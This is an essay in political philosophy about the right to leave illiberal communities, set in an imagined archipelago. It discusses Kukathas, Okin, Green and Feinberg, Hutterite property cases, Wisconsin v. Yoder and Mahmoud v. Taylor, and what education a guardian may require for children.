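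Critics also ask Kukathas why the elders' conscience entitles them to withhold the schooling a girl would need to leave, but not to lock the gate. He could answer that only locking the gate uses force. That is a reasonable place to draw the line, but his argument then rests on the special wrong of force rather than on conscience, since both the elders and the girl can appeal to conscience.

Kukathas's reliance on freedom of association raises a different problem on an island. In *The Right to Emigrate*, the philosopher Daniel Sharp (2023) writes about leaving states and treats leaving a social group as a separate matter. He points out that freedom of association may explain why a prisoner can quit the prison's book club, but not why he can walk out of the prison. In the archipelago, the group and the territory coincide. Christiantopia's elders could strike the daughter from the congregation's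 rolls and still refuse to let her board a ship. Kukathas can reply that the town's laws would still govern her while she remained there, and that her conscience may reject those laws.

Sharp also argues from equality that someone in a badly unequal relationship she can't change has a claim to leave it, as a wife may divorce a domineering husband. Many of Christiantopia's elders would reject this premise, since they may think God put them in charge. Still, the premise is about rank, so it would protect even a woman who had no interest in choosing her own way of life and only wanted a kinder master.

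### What may her neighbours do to her?

A right to leave is of little use to a woman who knows that her brothers will beat her if she goes, or that the council will take her father's shop. A guardian needs no new value to justify preventing these reprisals, because threatening to punish her for leaving is a way of stopping her from leaving. But the guardian does need more officers, who must protect her relatives in the town as well as the woman herself after she leaves.

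Other penalties consist entirely of things that people have a right to do. In *Culture and Equality* (2001), the British political philosopher Brian Barry sorted the costs of leaving into three kinds. *Intrinsic* costs are part of leaving itself. For example, a Catholic whom the Church excommunicates loses the sacraments, which no government could restore. *Associative* costs come from members using ordinary freedoms, such as refusing to eat with a former friend. *External* costs are those a group has no right to impose, such as dismissal from an ordinary job for leaving the employer's church. Barry thinks a state can do nothing about intrinsic costs and must tolerate associative ones, so it may reduce only external costs.

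This division works best in a mixed city, where a baker whose old congregation avoids him can sell to everybody else. If the whole town belongs to the congregation, the same individual refusals leave him with no customers. A guardian that followed Barry could force an employer to keep a worker who had lost her faith but couldn't make anyone speak to her. For a woman who sails away, the town's jobs matter less than whether her sisters may write to her, and such a guardian has no remedy if they choose not to.

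Harsh enforcement can also hurt the person it is meant to help. *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* argues that minority women often have good reasons to refuse the state's offer of liberation, because imprisoning their relatives is likely to bring the women more poverty and grief. UniGov's penalty is much worse than prison. If a daughter knows that UniGov will burn the city if her father bars the embassy door, she has every reason to say that he never did. A guardian that wants to hear complaints needs penalties that the complainant can bear to see imposed, such as a fine on the official who closed the harbour.

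### Leaving with nothing

The Interlake Colony's property rules made leaving very hard without any need for threats. Its terms were probably much like those of an Alberta colony, which Canada's Federal Court of Appeal set out in full in *Wipf v. The Queen* (1975). Under the Alberta terms, members gave the colony all their time and labour without pay. Anything they owned on joining, or inherited later, became the colony's, and anyone who left or was expelled took nothing. In return, the colony fed, housed and clothed its members, paid their doctors, taught their children and looked after them in old age.

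The tax authorities had tried to tax each Hutterite on a share of the farm's profits. The Court of Appeal found that members had no share to tax and received only their keep. It relied on *Hofer*, in which Justice Roland Ritchie had written for the majority that the Interlake Colony was "merely an arm of the church" and could not be a partnership, however prosperous it was. So a guardian that ordered a colony to pay its leavers would be giving them a claim that they did not already have in law and that the colony's rules deny to every member.

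One reason for doing so is fairness, since the people who left had helped to make the colony rich and those who stayed would enjoy the proceeds. Justice Louis-Philippe Pigeon, who dissented in *Hofer*, relied instead on religious freedom, which he argued includes the freedom to abandon a religion. He also argued that a church cannot make rules that deprive its members of that freedom. Pigeon thus treated a high enough cost of leaving as a loss of freedom, while Kukathas denies that it is one. Neither argument depends on whether a chosen life is better than an inherited one.

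The colony can reply that the guardian would be changing its faith. Janzen (2005) describes the Hutterite teaching that there is no private property in heaven, so there should be none among God's people on earth, and that a true Christian surrenders the individual will to God. If every member were entitled to a share on leaving, the colony would become a kind of joint investment, even if nobody ever collected. Kukathas recognises that consciences can clash in this way. He says the two sides should separate, but that no fundamental right can settle the terms, because the two sides disagree about what is fundamentally right. *Hofer* was a dispute about those terms, so under his theory the outcome is left to whoever already holds the land.

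Hutterites have divided property, however, when they had to. In the 1990s a schism split the Manitoba colonies into two nearly equal groups, and members of the same colony fought one another in court over its assets. Esau reports that the leaders eventually agreed to divide the disputed colonies' assets in proportion to the number of people on each side. Division is therefore possible, but both groups could go on holding their property in common, whereas a person who leaves alone with a share removes it from common ownership permanently.

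A smaller payment might avoid the conflict. The political theorist Jeff Spinner-Halev proposes, in a passage that Ben-Porath quotes, that the Hutterites set aside a small fund to pay people who leave a few thousand dollars, so that nobody became wealthy by going. Such a payment looks more like severance pay than a share in the farm, and a colony could regard it as charity towards someone who had worked hard and lost the faith. Spinner-Halev would not ask the same of the Amish, who can own property and save.

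Fair procedure alone would do much less. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada set aside expulsions at another Manitoba colony, Lakeside, because the members had not received adequate notice. The colony gave proper notice and expelled them again. According to Esau, a Manitoba court upheld the second expulsion and again ruled that the members had no claim to the assets, although they had lived on the colony all their lives. A guardian could guarantee everyone a hearing with proper notice, and expelled members could still leave with no share of the assets and only the skills they already had.

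### Knowing that there is somewhere else

Baccarini and Perhat think Fatima's contentment makes Kukathas's case look easy. So they imagine Meliha, who lives in a closed community where women's only right is to leave. She may decide what to cook and when to clean, but must otherwise follow her husband and tradition. She thinks this is unjust, but she has no idea that women live differently elsewhere. Although nobody holds her there, she spends her life acting against her conscience.

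Meliha's case is a serious problem for Kukathas. He would say that she is free to leave whether she knows it or not, but the point of that freedom was to let people live by their conscience, and it doesn't help her do that if she doesn't know she has it. Telling her that she may go, and that other places exist, serves the value he starts from. It is also fairly cheap. A guardian could send every adult a letter once a year, or broadcast in the local language, though it would have to make sure the letter reached Meliha and not just her husband.

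Baccarini and Perhat compare Fatima with a second character, Meghan, a judge who convicts someone after an intelligence agency has hidden part of the evidence. Meghan follows her honest judgement, but they say that she acts on the conscience of the people who manipulated her. In their view, Fatima's contentment may prove as little as Meghan's honesty if Fatima's community has controlled what she could learn.

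Fatima's case is most like Meghan's when her community lies to her. If the elders tell Fatima that outsiders will kill her on the beach, the guardian may correct them for the same reason someone should tell Meghan about the missing evidence. But the agency knew the truth and hid it, whereas Fatima's parents may have told her everything they believe. They might not mention other islands because they have never thought much about them. In that case, we can call Fatima uninformed, but it is a stretch to say that she is following somebody else's conscience.

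### Being able to judge

Galston thinks a meaningful right to leave requires much more than notice. Members must know about alternatives and be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing and other non-physical coercion, and be able to take part in at least one other way of life. These are demanding conditions for a philosopher who builds liberalism on diversity. Ben-Porath notes that Galston nevertheless opposes using schools to promote autonomy, because the habit might spread into people's private lives and undermine their ability to live by their deepest beliefs. It is hard to see how a school could teach children to assess other ways of life without also leading them to assess their own.

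Susan Okin's *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) argues that these conditions fail for a great many women because of how their groups raise them. In many cultures girls get less schooling than their brothers, which makes it harder for them to earn a living or understand the law outside the group. They marry earlier, often to men their families choose, and may have children to care for before they are able to live on their own. Many are also taught that a woman's worth lies in obedience and service, which can make leaving seem shameful or keep them from considering it at all. A formal right to leave is therefore worth much less to girls than to boys, even when it is the same for both.

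Okin also argued that a group has to listen to members who could plausibly leave, so those least able to leave have the least influence on its rules. She added that many women want to keep their religion and culture but be treated better within them, and should not have to give them up to get better treatment. An essay in Boston Review that builds on her work likewise calls exit crucial for women but not sufficient, given what some religious institutions teach girls. Okin's evidence is good support for the claim that the exit right is unequal in practice. It can't show how many women stay because they are unable to leave, since a woman with little schooling and an early marriage may also be a devout believer who would have stayed anyway.

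Kukathas returned to the subject in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), a chapter that Sharp cites as a contrast to the view that a chance to leave does not make an otherwise intolerable inequality harmless. Kukathas thinks a chance to leave can excuse much more than Sharp or Okin allows, because he thinks people are free if they may act on the preferences they have. "A person's preferences have no bearing on whether or not he is free," he writes in a passage that Fagan quotes. On this account, a girl whose upbringing makes her want to obey is still free. Kukathas also distrusts any state that has the authority to decide which upbringings are morally acceptable.

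That reply is consistent with every fact Okin reports. It is fairly strong against her point about upbringing, since upbringing shapes everyone's preferences, including those of girls in liberal homes. It is weaker on schooling and marriage, which can hold back a woman who already wants to leave. She may be twenty, with three small children, and unable to read the notice at the harbour. Kukathas has to say that she is free to leave even though leaving is hard, which brings back the question of whether a community may make leaving hard on purpose.

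Fagan, who works on human rights at the University of Essex, thinks that even Okin's remedies may not help some women. He distinguishes three ways a culture can constrain a member. It may forbid what she wants to do, or allow it but impose a penalty, such as banishment. Or it may do neither, but have shaped her so thoroughly that she would lose much of her sense of who she is if she acted differently. Defenders of exit overlook this third constraint.

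His evidence comes from Sawitri Saharso's research on Hindustani wives in the Netherlands. These women had the same legal right to divorce as anyone else. But they had grown up believing that a wife must obey her husband unconditionally and that marriage makes a woman mature. Their religion forbade divorce and remarriage, and a wife who went back to her parents would disgrace them. To leave a husband who beat her, a woman had to leave everyone who knew her. Another Hindu woman whom Fagan quotes compares her culture to blood running through every vein, and calls the honour she is expected to uphold false.

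That last woman's case supports Fagan's argument but also raises a difficulty for it. She sees her situation very clearly, so her culture has not taken away her power to judge it. The study also concerns leaving a marriage, and much of what it describes is penalty, such as disgrace and isolation. Still, it shows that using the same legal right can be far harder on one woman than on another. In a later article, *The challenge of cultural diversity*, Fagan (2018) argues that to use the right effectively, a person must see herself as an agent who matters morally and be able to imagine a different kind of life. A guardian can print a list of islands, but it could hardly give someone a sense of her own worth without taking a large part in her upbringing.

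Baccarini and Perhat discuss a version of the archipelago from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, who would allow theocratic islands only if they taught their young people to make free, rational and informed choices and gave them the skills to live well elsewhere. Otsuka admits that these requirements may threaten the survival of illiberal communities. Baccarini and Perhat conclude that the communities' leaders would refuse to comply. They ask who would have the authority to make them, and how an archipelago with such an authority would differ from a liberal state that tolerates a wide range of associations.

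### The people who stay

These demands would all help someone to leave, but they wouldn't help a woman whose husband beats her and who intends to stay with her children, her parents and her church. The legal philosopher Leslie Green considers people in her position in *Rights of Exit* (1998). Green notes that churches, universities and families restrict their members in ways that would be plainly unjust between a state and its citizens, and that they tell anyone who complains to love it or leave it.

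Green asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving one's country that members need no rights except exit. People may freely take on great risks, as Kukathas insists, but nobody thinks an open border entitles a government to flog its citizens. In an earlier essay, "Internal Minorities and Their Rights" (1995), Green wrote that leaving a religion or culture can be wrenching and disorienting, so the possibility of leaving doesn't prove that those who stay do so voluntarily, at least not in a sense strong enough to cancel their other rights.

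Green distinguishes two purposes people give to the right to leave: protecting those who go, and excusing how the community treats those who stay, on the theory that they could have left too. When leaving is very hard, the right can still protect those who go, as it did for people who left a colony with nothing, but it is a poor excuse for how the community treats everyone else. Sharp makes a similar point about the old theory that people consent to a government by continuing to live under it. Consent requires a genuine alternative that doesn't involve extreme hardship, and for most people emigration is too hard to count as one.

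Kukathas himself seems to think a right to leave is not enough. *Rights of Exit* notes that he would hold groups to a ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, though nothing in his argument leads to one. If the freedom to leave were enough to justify whatever a group does to its members, the ban would have no purpose. Green also cites *Thomas v. Norris* (1992), in which a man won damages from members of his First Nation who had seized him and put him through an initiation against his will. He had never taken up the tradition, so a right to leave it would not have helped him, and he needed a harm floor that included a rule against seizing people.

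### Somewhere to arrive

Kukathas asks little of the community itself, but he wrote that the most important condition for a substantive freedom to leave is a wider society that is open to people who want to go. Ben-Porath agrees but thinks an open society is not enough. She proposes intervening less inside the community and doing much more for people once they are out, through what she calls entrance paths.

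She draws her cases from the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. Its leader, Warren Jeffs, needed fewer young men than young women, and he expelled some of the sect's "lost boys". Others chose to go. Many of them suffered unemployment and drug or alcohol abuse afterwards, which may well have discouraged other boys from leaving. Texas authorities later took 439 children and young women from the sect's ranch after allegations of rape and forced underage marriage, though some of the women said they did not want to go.

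Ben-Porath would treat two members of this sect differently. Teresa is seventeen and has a baby, apparently by a relative twice her age. The state should enforce the laws on consent and marriage for her as it would for any other girl. Franky stopped believing what Jeffs taught and left in his late teens. Nobody had violated his rights, so the state had no reason to change the sect in advance for his benefit. It should help him now that he has left, roughly as it helps a legal immigrant.

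She has practical help in mind. Utah's emancipation law, like similar ones in other states, lets some runaway and homeless minors act as legal adults, so that they can take a job or see a doctor without a guardian's signature. Community colleges could look for students through organisations of former members, which the state could support with tax relief. When the US Supreme Court let Amish children in Wisconsin finish school two years early, the state might have set up a fund for the adult education of any who later struggled to find work. She would also use public money to pay for Spinner-Halev's grants to departing Hutterites, because the wider society gains the members the colony loses and should pay for the free movement between groups that it believes in.

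This would have given the plaintiffs in *Hofer* a start in life without making the colony sell land or change its theology. It also answers much of the complaint that a guardian intrudes, since almost all the work takes place outside the community. But it comes too late for Meliha, who will never use a college fund she has not heard of. Ben-Porath thinks it goes too far to require that all children be educated about their opportunities, and she deliberately aims her policies at adults and older teenagers. Help that only former members can claim also rewards leaving, and the elders will certainly object to that. The grant may draw people out of a poor colony who would never have left over doctrine.

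The proposal also depends on a large society with jobs, colleges and a treasury. The archipelago has only other islands, most of which admit nobody who rejects their charter. If UniGov makes one of them accept the daughter, it overrides that island's freedom to choose its members to protect her freedom to leave. It could instead run its own island for people with nowhere else to go, and fund it with a levy that Christiantopia would resent. Sharp argues that the egalitarian case for a right to emigrate also supports a kind of right to immigrate, so somebody would owe the daughter admission. UniGov could meet that duty without sending officers into Christiantopia, though it would have to govern the place where she settled.

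### Where autonomy comes in

A guardian can offer a refuge, the top step of the ladder, without valuing autonomy. The guardian only has to believe that a person who may not be held by force should not starve or drown for having left. The guardian may need to value autonomy one step lower, at the ability to judge, depending on whom the guardian is trying to help.

Baccarini and Perhat deny that it is necessary. They want the state to secure the capabilities people need for effective choice, including the ability to evaluate their own condition. They say such choice can be equated with autonomy, but they want the state to secure these capabilities for the sake of conscience. Nobody has to use them, and the state would not object to a woman who prefers to live like Fatima. Their argument succeeds for Meliha, who already objects to her life. Teaching her to read a contract or compare two islands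 helps her act on her own objection.

Fatima has no such objection. The best reason to teach her the same things is that nobody can tell, when two girls are six years old, which will grow up to object. A guardian might therefore teach both of them as a precaution, and protecting conscience would be enough to justify this. It is harder to say how much they should be taught. Literacy, some arithmetic and a language that people speak on other islands would help Meliha greatly and do limited damage to Fatima's village. A habit of questioning whatever one's parents believe would help Meliha a little more, but it might end the way of life that Fatima would have been content with. If the guardian insists on teaching it anyway, it must think that unexamined contentment is worth disturbing, which means it values autonomy for its own sake.

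Okin's argument only partly avoids this problem. A guardian could require a community to teach girls whatever it teaches boys, because an exit right should not be worth more to one sex than to the other. But this requirement rests on equality between men and women, which many illiberal communities reject as firmly as they reject autonomy. A community could also meet it while teaching both girls and boys very little.

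## What may a guardian require for children?

A guardian that requires equal lessons for girls and boys must still decide how much each child has to be taught. Christiantopia's adults read the charter and chose to sail there, but children born there made no such choice. A guardian can ask an adult what she wants and protect her while she does it, but a six-year-old's wants are still forming, mostly under the influence of people who hope she will stay. If they succeed in raising her to stay, she will never think of going to the embassy, so no one will have to stop her from leaving.

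Nozick saw this difficulty and wrote that "in some way" somebody must make sure that children know the range of alternatives in the world. He added that a community might think it important that its young people not hear about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away. Mark Friedman notes in *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children*, a post on Natural Rights Libertarian, that Nozick openly left the matter unresolved. This is a serious gap in his theory, because bad communities are supposed to lose their members to better ones, and people can't move to places they have never heard of.

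### UniGov's class

In Alexander's Slate Star Codex story, UniGov requires every child to take its class, whatever other schooling the child gets. The teacher describes the other communities, gives "a basic non-brainwashed view of the world" and explains how to find the nearest official who accepts requests to leave. Strict child-rearing laws go with the class, but Alexander doesn't spell them out, though child abuse is one of his worries.

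The class is an exception to another of UniGov's rules, that each community decides how much information it wants from the rest of the archipelago and nobody may force more on it. A colony that rejects modern technology can keep out televisions but must still admit the teacher. Alexander could reply that the adults chose their isolation and the children did not. That is reasonable, but it means parents may not choose isolation for their children, which many of the colonists sailed to do.

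A "non-brainwashed" view is also hard to define. Suppose a child asks her teacher how old the earth is. Her parents sincerely believe it is six thousand years old and have told her so. If the teacher says four and a half billion, UniGov has taken a side. If he says that people disagree, he misleads her about geology and still annoys her parents. UniGov might instead define brainwashing by its methods, such as repetition, isolation and punishing children for asking questions. But nearly all parents repeat themselves, keep some ideas away from small children, and sometimes end an argument with "because I say so". An official who objects to these habits only in religious homes is objecting to the religion. He could more easily justify objecting to a few extreme methods, such as telling a child that people on the next island eat runaways.

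The teacher's list of communities always starts with the capital. UniGov runs the capital, which admits anyone, and considers it a "neutral option" for people with no particular preference. Christiantopia's parents probably see the capital as the godless world they sailed away from. A child with no strong preference may well pick the first place on the list, so UniGov would do better to list the islands by distance.

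Alexander also sets no minimum age for asking to leave. An eight-year-old who has quarrelled with his father could follow the teacher's directions to the embassy, and UniGov would have to either fly him out or refuse him until he is older. If it makes everyone wait until eighteen, a colony that marries its girls at fifteen will have settled most of their future before they can leave.

A class that covered much less would avoid many of these problems. The teacher could hand out a map, explain where the embassy is and how old someone must be to use it, and not discuss the age of the earth. The parents would still object that he has taught their children to see home as one place among many.

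### Keeping a future open

In "The Child's Right to an Open Future" (1980), the philosopher Joel Feinberg pointed out that people can violate some of a child's rights before the child is able to use them. A two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but anyone who cut off her legs would violate her right to do so later. Feinberg called these rights-in-trust, and thought that freedom of religion was one of them. He wanted education to send children into adult life with "as many open opportunities as possible".

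This approach looks ideal for a guardian because it starts from adult rights that the guardian already enforces. If women may leave Christiantopia, then a girl there holds that right in trust until she grows up, and the town violates it in advance if it raises her unable to read or to speak a language used elsewhere.

Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, argues that the derivation fails. Cutting off a baby's legs is already an assault on the baby, whatever she might have done later. It also destroys an ability, while a narrow education mostly removes some of the things a person could do with her abilities. Millum draws a comparison with the right to own property, which doesn't entitle anyone to a particular piece of property.

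He finds another gap in the appeal to autonomy. Others may not make an adult's important choices for her, because they must respect what she decides now. If Amitabh agrees today to lend Bailu his pen, it doesn't matter that he refused yesterday and would refuse tomorrow. A small child has not yet made any decision of this kind for others to respect. So the fact that nobody may choose a woman's religion for her at thirty doesn't show that nobody may choose it for her at three.

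Feinberg's right is also hard to apply. If it covers every option that an adult may choose, no family could satisfy it, since a child can't spend the same hour on both piano and gymnastics. Most philosophers who use the idea ask only for a reasonable range of options. Millum finds that more plausible, but points out that we can't determine from adult rights which options belong in the range. In a later article, *No right to an open future*, he concludes that the sound claims people make in the name of this right rest on children's interests or on other, uncontroversial rights.

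If Millum is correct, a guardian can't work out a curriculum from the exit right. It must say what is good for children, and the colonies disagree about that. They disagree less about the minimum education, because very few people think illiteracy is good for a child.

A child also has interests besides keeping options open. Canopy Forum's *Yoders Rumspringa* (2026) describes the case of M.B., a boy in West Virginia. In 2023 he went as a newborn to an Old Order Amish foster family who had already taken in his three sisters. The Old Order Amish are Christians who live apart from the wider society and restrict technology. M.B.'s court-appointed representative asked the court to move him, arguing that he would miss out on education, health care and exposure to technology. The court let him stay with his sisters and the only family he had known, and in November 2025 the state's highest court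 unanimously agreed. A judge who cared only about how many options M.B. would have at eighteen would probably have moved him.

### Choice, faith and character

Amy Gutmann, an American political theorist, argued in *Democratic Education* (1987) that the same principle that commits a state to giving adults freedom also commits it to educating children to use that freedom. In her view, children need to learn respect for other ways of life and the intellectual skills to compare those ways with their parents' own. Parents may teach their faith, but neither they nor the state may use education to suppress rational consideration of alternatives.

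"Civic Education and Social Diversity" (1995) argues that political liberals, who want to avoid promoting autonomy, will end up teaching much the same things as liberals who promote it. Democratic citizens have to respect one another and argue about laws that bind them all, which takes mostly the same skills as choosing a way of life.

That second argument works well for Wisconsin but less well for the archipelago. The islanders share an army and a few taxes, but they don't make one another's marriage laws, and their children would need little schooling to learn to leave the other islands in peace. Without a shared democracy to appeal to, Gutmann has to rely on the value of being able to choose, which Christiantopia disputes.

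Galston, whose liberalism of diversity is meant to leave room for believers, replied to this kind of view in *Liberal Purposes* (1991). He argued that a state may teach children to obey the law and tolerate their neighbours, but should not teach them to be sceptical about the way of life they inherited. He thought people can tolerate beliefs they are sure are wrong, and that a free society should let them live unexamined lives. He also thought that children in modern liberal societies were more likely to believe nothing deeply than to believe something too deeply. That may be true of American suburbs, but it is no reason to worry about Christiantopia. In later work he defended parents' liberty to raise children by their own understanding of what gives life value, but not to deprive their children of the same liberty.

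Shelley Burtt, another political theorist, questions whether a sheltered religious upbringing makes children unable to think. In "Religious Parents, Secular Schools" (1994), she argued that children can learn to reason well within a faith. A girl who must apply scripture to a quarrel between friends has to interpret a text, weigh duties and judge her own motives. Burtt later denied that parents owe their children an open future. She thinks parents owe children what they need to live well, including the strength of character to act on their convictions. If the daughter in Christiantopia can defy her whole town, she may have learned that strength from the stories of martyrs she heard there.

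This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks only a liberal education produces independent people, but it doesn't show that children don't need information. Meliha, who lived in a closed community, didn't know that women lived differently elsewhere, and she could have been a brilliant interpreter of scripture without knowing it.

### No upbringing is neutral

Parents can object that any school helps form the child. The U.S. Supreme Court raised this objection in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), a case about Amish teenagers. The Court wrote that if the state could require two more years of high school, the state would "in large measure influence, if not determine" the children's religious future. That is plausible, but fourteen years in an Amish home had already influenced their religious future in the same way.

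Feinberg suggested that a neutral upbringing might be one in which the state lets the widest and most random possible mixture of influences work on a child, so that her own talents and inclinations decide the result. But nobody could arrange this, and it would probably produce a particular kind of person, one who is used to variety and expects to sample it. Feinberg also recognised that a child can't simply determine her own life, because her upbringing helps to form the self that would determine it.

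So the lack of neutrality counts equally against the guardian and the parents, and can't settle which of them should decide. If it were wrong to shape a child without her consent, nobody could rightly raise one. The philosopher Robert Noggle points out in *Special Agents* that parents routinely exercise power that would be oppressive between adults. If children are persons, he writes, this power needs a justification, or else it is "yet another immoral form of tyranny". Peter Vallentyne argues in *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003) that people who hold childrearing rights must ensure that their holding them is in the child's best interest, and that custodial parents therefore have far fewer rights than most people think.

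There are better arguments for parents. Small children need particular adults who love them, and it is hard to live closely with a child for years without passing on one's beliefs. There is also an argument from scale. In *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925), which was quoted in *Yoder*, the Court denied that a state has any general power to "standardize its children" by making them all attend public schools. A mother who teaches her four children something false misleads only them, but if UniGov teaches the same mistake in its class, it misleads every child in the archipelago, and there may be nobody left who can correct it.

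The argument from scale doesn't depend on parents being wise, and it is a good reason to keep UniGov's class short. But it also counts against the town if Christiantopia has only one school and one church, because its children then already hear the same thing from everybody, and a visiting teacher would make their upbringing less uniform.

### The Amish teenagers

American judges have had to decide how much parents may withhold from their children. A guardian wouldn't be bound by the U.S. Constitution, but it would face many of the same arguments.

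Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy kept three children aged fourteen and fifteen at home after the eighth grade, and a county court fined each father five dollars. Their lawyer had suggested a compromise used in Pennsylvania, where Amish teenagers spent three hours a week at an Amish vocational school, worked at home for the rest of the week and kept a journal. The state superintendent refused because this arrangement was not "substantially equivalent" to ordinary schooling.

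The case went to the Supreme Court, and the fathers won. Wisconsin argued that education prepares people to be good citizens and support themselves. Chief Justice Warren Burger agreed, but wrote that the Amish were already law-abiding and self-sufficient. He thought the value of schooling depends on the life it prepares a child for, and that one or two more years would add little to life on an Amish farm. This reasoning works only for children who will stay on the farm. Burger called it "highly speculative" that those who left would be unprepared, and expected them to find jobs because of their habits of hard work.

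Justice Byron White voted with Burger but had more reservations. He noted that some children might want to become ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and thought a state could properly try to give them an option besides the life they had known. He considered the case close and would have seen it very differently if the parents had refused all schooling.

Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, treats *Yoder* as a test of the right Feinberg proposed, because the case shows what happens to a fifteen-year-old who has no say in her own education. Feinberg found it plausible that two more years of schooling would benefit an Amish child less than they would harm the community.

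Burger's reasoning would do little to help most communities in the archipelago. He relied on the Amish's three centuries of history, and stressed that they were not a group claiming to have recently discovered a "progressive" way to raise children. He also said that someone who rejected modern society for philosophical reasons, as Thoreau did at Walden Pond, would have no claim under the religion clauses. Christiantopia is new, and the dieters who banned open boxes of doughnuts are not a religious group. A guardian that followed Burger would favour old religious communities over all other illiberal ones.

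Justice William Douglas, who dissented in part, wanted the courts to hear from the children. Frieda Yoder had testified that her own religion kept her out of high school, so Douglas agreed with the decision about her father. Nobody had asked Barbara Miller or Vernon Yutzy for their views, and he wanted new hearings for them because, he wrote, the student's future was at stake, not the parents'. He thought it wouldn't be hard to ask every Amish child of school age in Wisconsin, since a survey had found only 256. The majority answered that the state had never accused these parents of overruling their children. It left open what should happen if a child wanted to go to school and her parents refused.

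A guardian could easily adopt Douglas's idea by having someone speak to each teenager in private. This would help a girl who already wanted more schooling, but it would do less for one who had been taught that high school was worldly, and nothing for a six-year-old. Frieda testified while the state was prosecuting her father, when a daughter would find it hard to disagree with him.

American lawyers also connect this case with the right to leave a religion. Rothschild (2025), in *The Right to Exit Religion*, understands that right as the ability to get out of a religious community and enter a new one, and finds it recognised in *Yoder*. No court squarely upheld it until 2022, when California judges refused to hold a former Scientologist to an agreement to take future disputes to Scientology's own arbitrators. On this reading, *Yoder* recognised a right to leave while letting parents withhold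 schooling that might have made leaving easier.

### Reading about other people's beliefs

UniGov's teacher only describes how other people live and doesn't ask anyone to give up a religion. In *Mozert v. Hawkins County Board of Education* (1987), Chief Judge Lively had to decide whether such descriptions alone burden a child's faith.

In 1983 the schools of Hawkins County, Tennessee, adopted a new series of reading books. Vicki Frost, a born-again Christian, found a story about telepathy in her daughter's sixth-grade reader. She then spent more than two hundred hours with the series and sorted her objections into seventeen categories, including evolution, pacifism and magic. Some schools let children use older books in another room until the county board ended this. Seven families sued, and a trial court awarded them an exemption and more than $50,000.

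The appeal court reversed this. Lively held that the school had only exposed the children to ideas, without making them affirm or deny a belief or do anything their religion forbade. Frost had said that her family could not accept other religious views "on an equal basis with ours". Lively replied that the schools taught civil tolerance, which means living peacefully with people of other faiths, and did not require anyone to think that all faiths are equal.

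UniGov could defend its class in the same way. But Judge Danny Boggs, who agreed with the result, doubted that one can separate exposure from conduct so neatly. He pointed out that the Catholic Church kept a list of forbidden books until the 1960s, and that reading one was a mortal sin. For a Catholic child then, reading a listed book was itself forbidden conduct. Christiantopia's parents could believe the same about listening to UniGov's teacher.

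Lively also noted that Tennessee parents could send their children to church schools or teach them at home, where the state did not control the curriculum. Children cannot avoid UniGov's class in these ways, so his ruling only partly supports requiring it.

In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Muslim, Catholic and Orthodox Christian parents who had sued to take their children out of lessons using storybooks with gay and transgender characters. Montgomery County, Maryland, had introduced the books into its elementary schools and at first let parents opt out. It then withdrew the option, saying that the growing number of requests would disrupt classes. Six of the nine justices ordered the county to warn the parents before using such books and to excuse their children while the case continues.

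Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that judges should ask whether a lesson substantially interferes with a child's religious development or poses "a very real threat of undermining" what the parents want to pass on, whether or not the lesson is called exposure. The answer depends partly on the child's age and on whether the school presents the material neutrally or pressures children to conform. In this case, the county had suggested that if a pupil said that someone born a girl can't be a boy, the teacher should call the comment hurtful. Howe (2025), in *Court allows parents to opt their children out of school lessons*, quotes Justice Clarence Thomas's separate objection to an attempt to "standardize" pupils' views. The three dissenters thought the lessons taught that gay and transgender people exist and that children should be kind to them.

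A neutral description is hard to write. In one of the books, a girl whose uncle is engaged to his boyfriend asks why he is getting married, and her mother says that grown-ups who love each other very much sometimes do. Alito took this as a subtle moral message that contradicted the parents' religion. UniGov's teacher has to tell children in Christiantopia about an island of lesbian separatists. If he explains the place as its residents would, the parents will take that as approval. He would be safer saying only where it is and who lives there, and even safer waiting until the children were teenagers.

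UniGov could also let parents opt out, as the Maryland parents may for now. But a Maryland child who misses a storybook still meets classmates from other kinds of families every day, while a child in Christiantopia may have no other source of information. The parents most likely to opt out are those who most want their children never to hear about the alternatives. A better compromise would be to end the opt-out at thirteen or fourteen, so that parents could control the early years without keeping their children uninformed permanently.

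### Four mandates

On matters other than bodily harm, a guardian could require nothing for children, or it could require basic skills, information about alternatives, or education for autonomy. Each of these requirements reaches further into family life than the one before it.

| Mandate | What the guardian checks | What parents must accept | Which children it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing | Those who never learn to read or hear of the embassy |
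| Basic skills | Tests of reading, arithmetic and a widely used language | Lessons and an examination | Those who can read but know of nowhere else |
| Information | Whether each child has had the class | An outsider describing other ways of life | Those who know of other places but think only wicked people go there |
| Autonomy | Whether children can question how they were raised | Lessons in judging the family's own beliefs | Those who would have been happier without the doubts |

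Friedman prefers the first of these. He thinks a libertarian may coerce innocent parents only to prevent something close to a moral catastrophe, and he doubts that such cases will be common. He argues that a community has to trade to buy medicine and other goods, so it has good reason to teach its children useful skills, and that trade will bring news of the outside world. He also fears that a schooling law would suit some families badly and would let officials prescribe correct opinions. His argument about trade is weak, because a colony can have two men sell its wheat while everyone else stays in the fields.

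If children don't get an adequate education, Friedman would let them sue their parents or the community's leaders for damages once they are adults. The guardian would not need inspectors, and a court would hear the complaint from the person affected. The threat of a lawsuit might also persuade some parents to teach more.

But the worst-educated children are the least likely to sue. A young woman who can't read and has never met an outsider may not know that her schooling was poor, or that there is a court. Friedman suggests that a relative might sue for her, though he sees complications. In a closed colony, the relative would probably share her parents' views. If the colony owns everything in common, her parents will have nothing to pay her with, and a judgment against the leaders could take land from people who never wronged her.

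Money may also come too late, because some skills, as Millum notes, are very hard to learn after childhood. And Friedman doesn't really avoid a common standard, because the courts would have to decide what "minimally adequate" means, and after enough verdicts the islands would have a schooling law written by judges. Parents would find out what it required after their children had grown up. The lawsuit makes more sense as a backup to a published standard than as a replacement for one.

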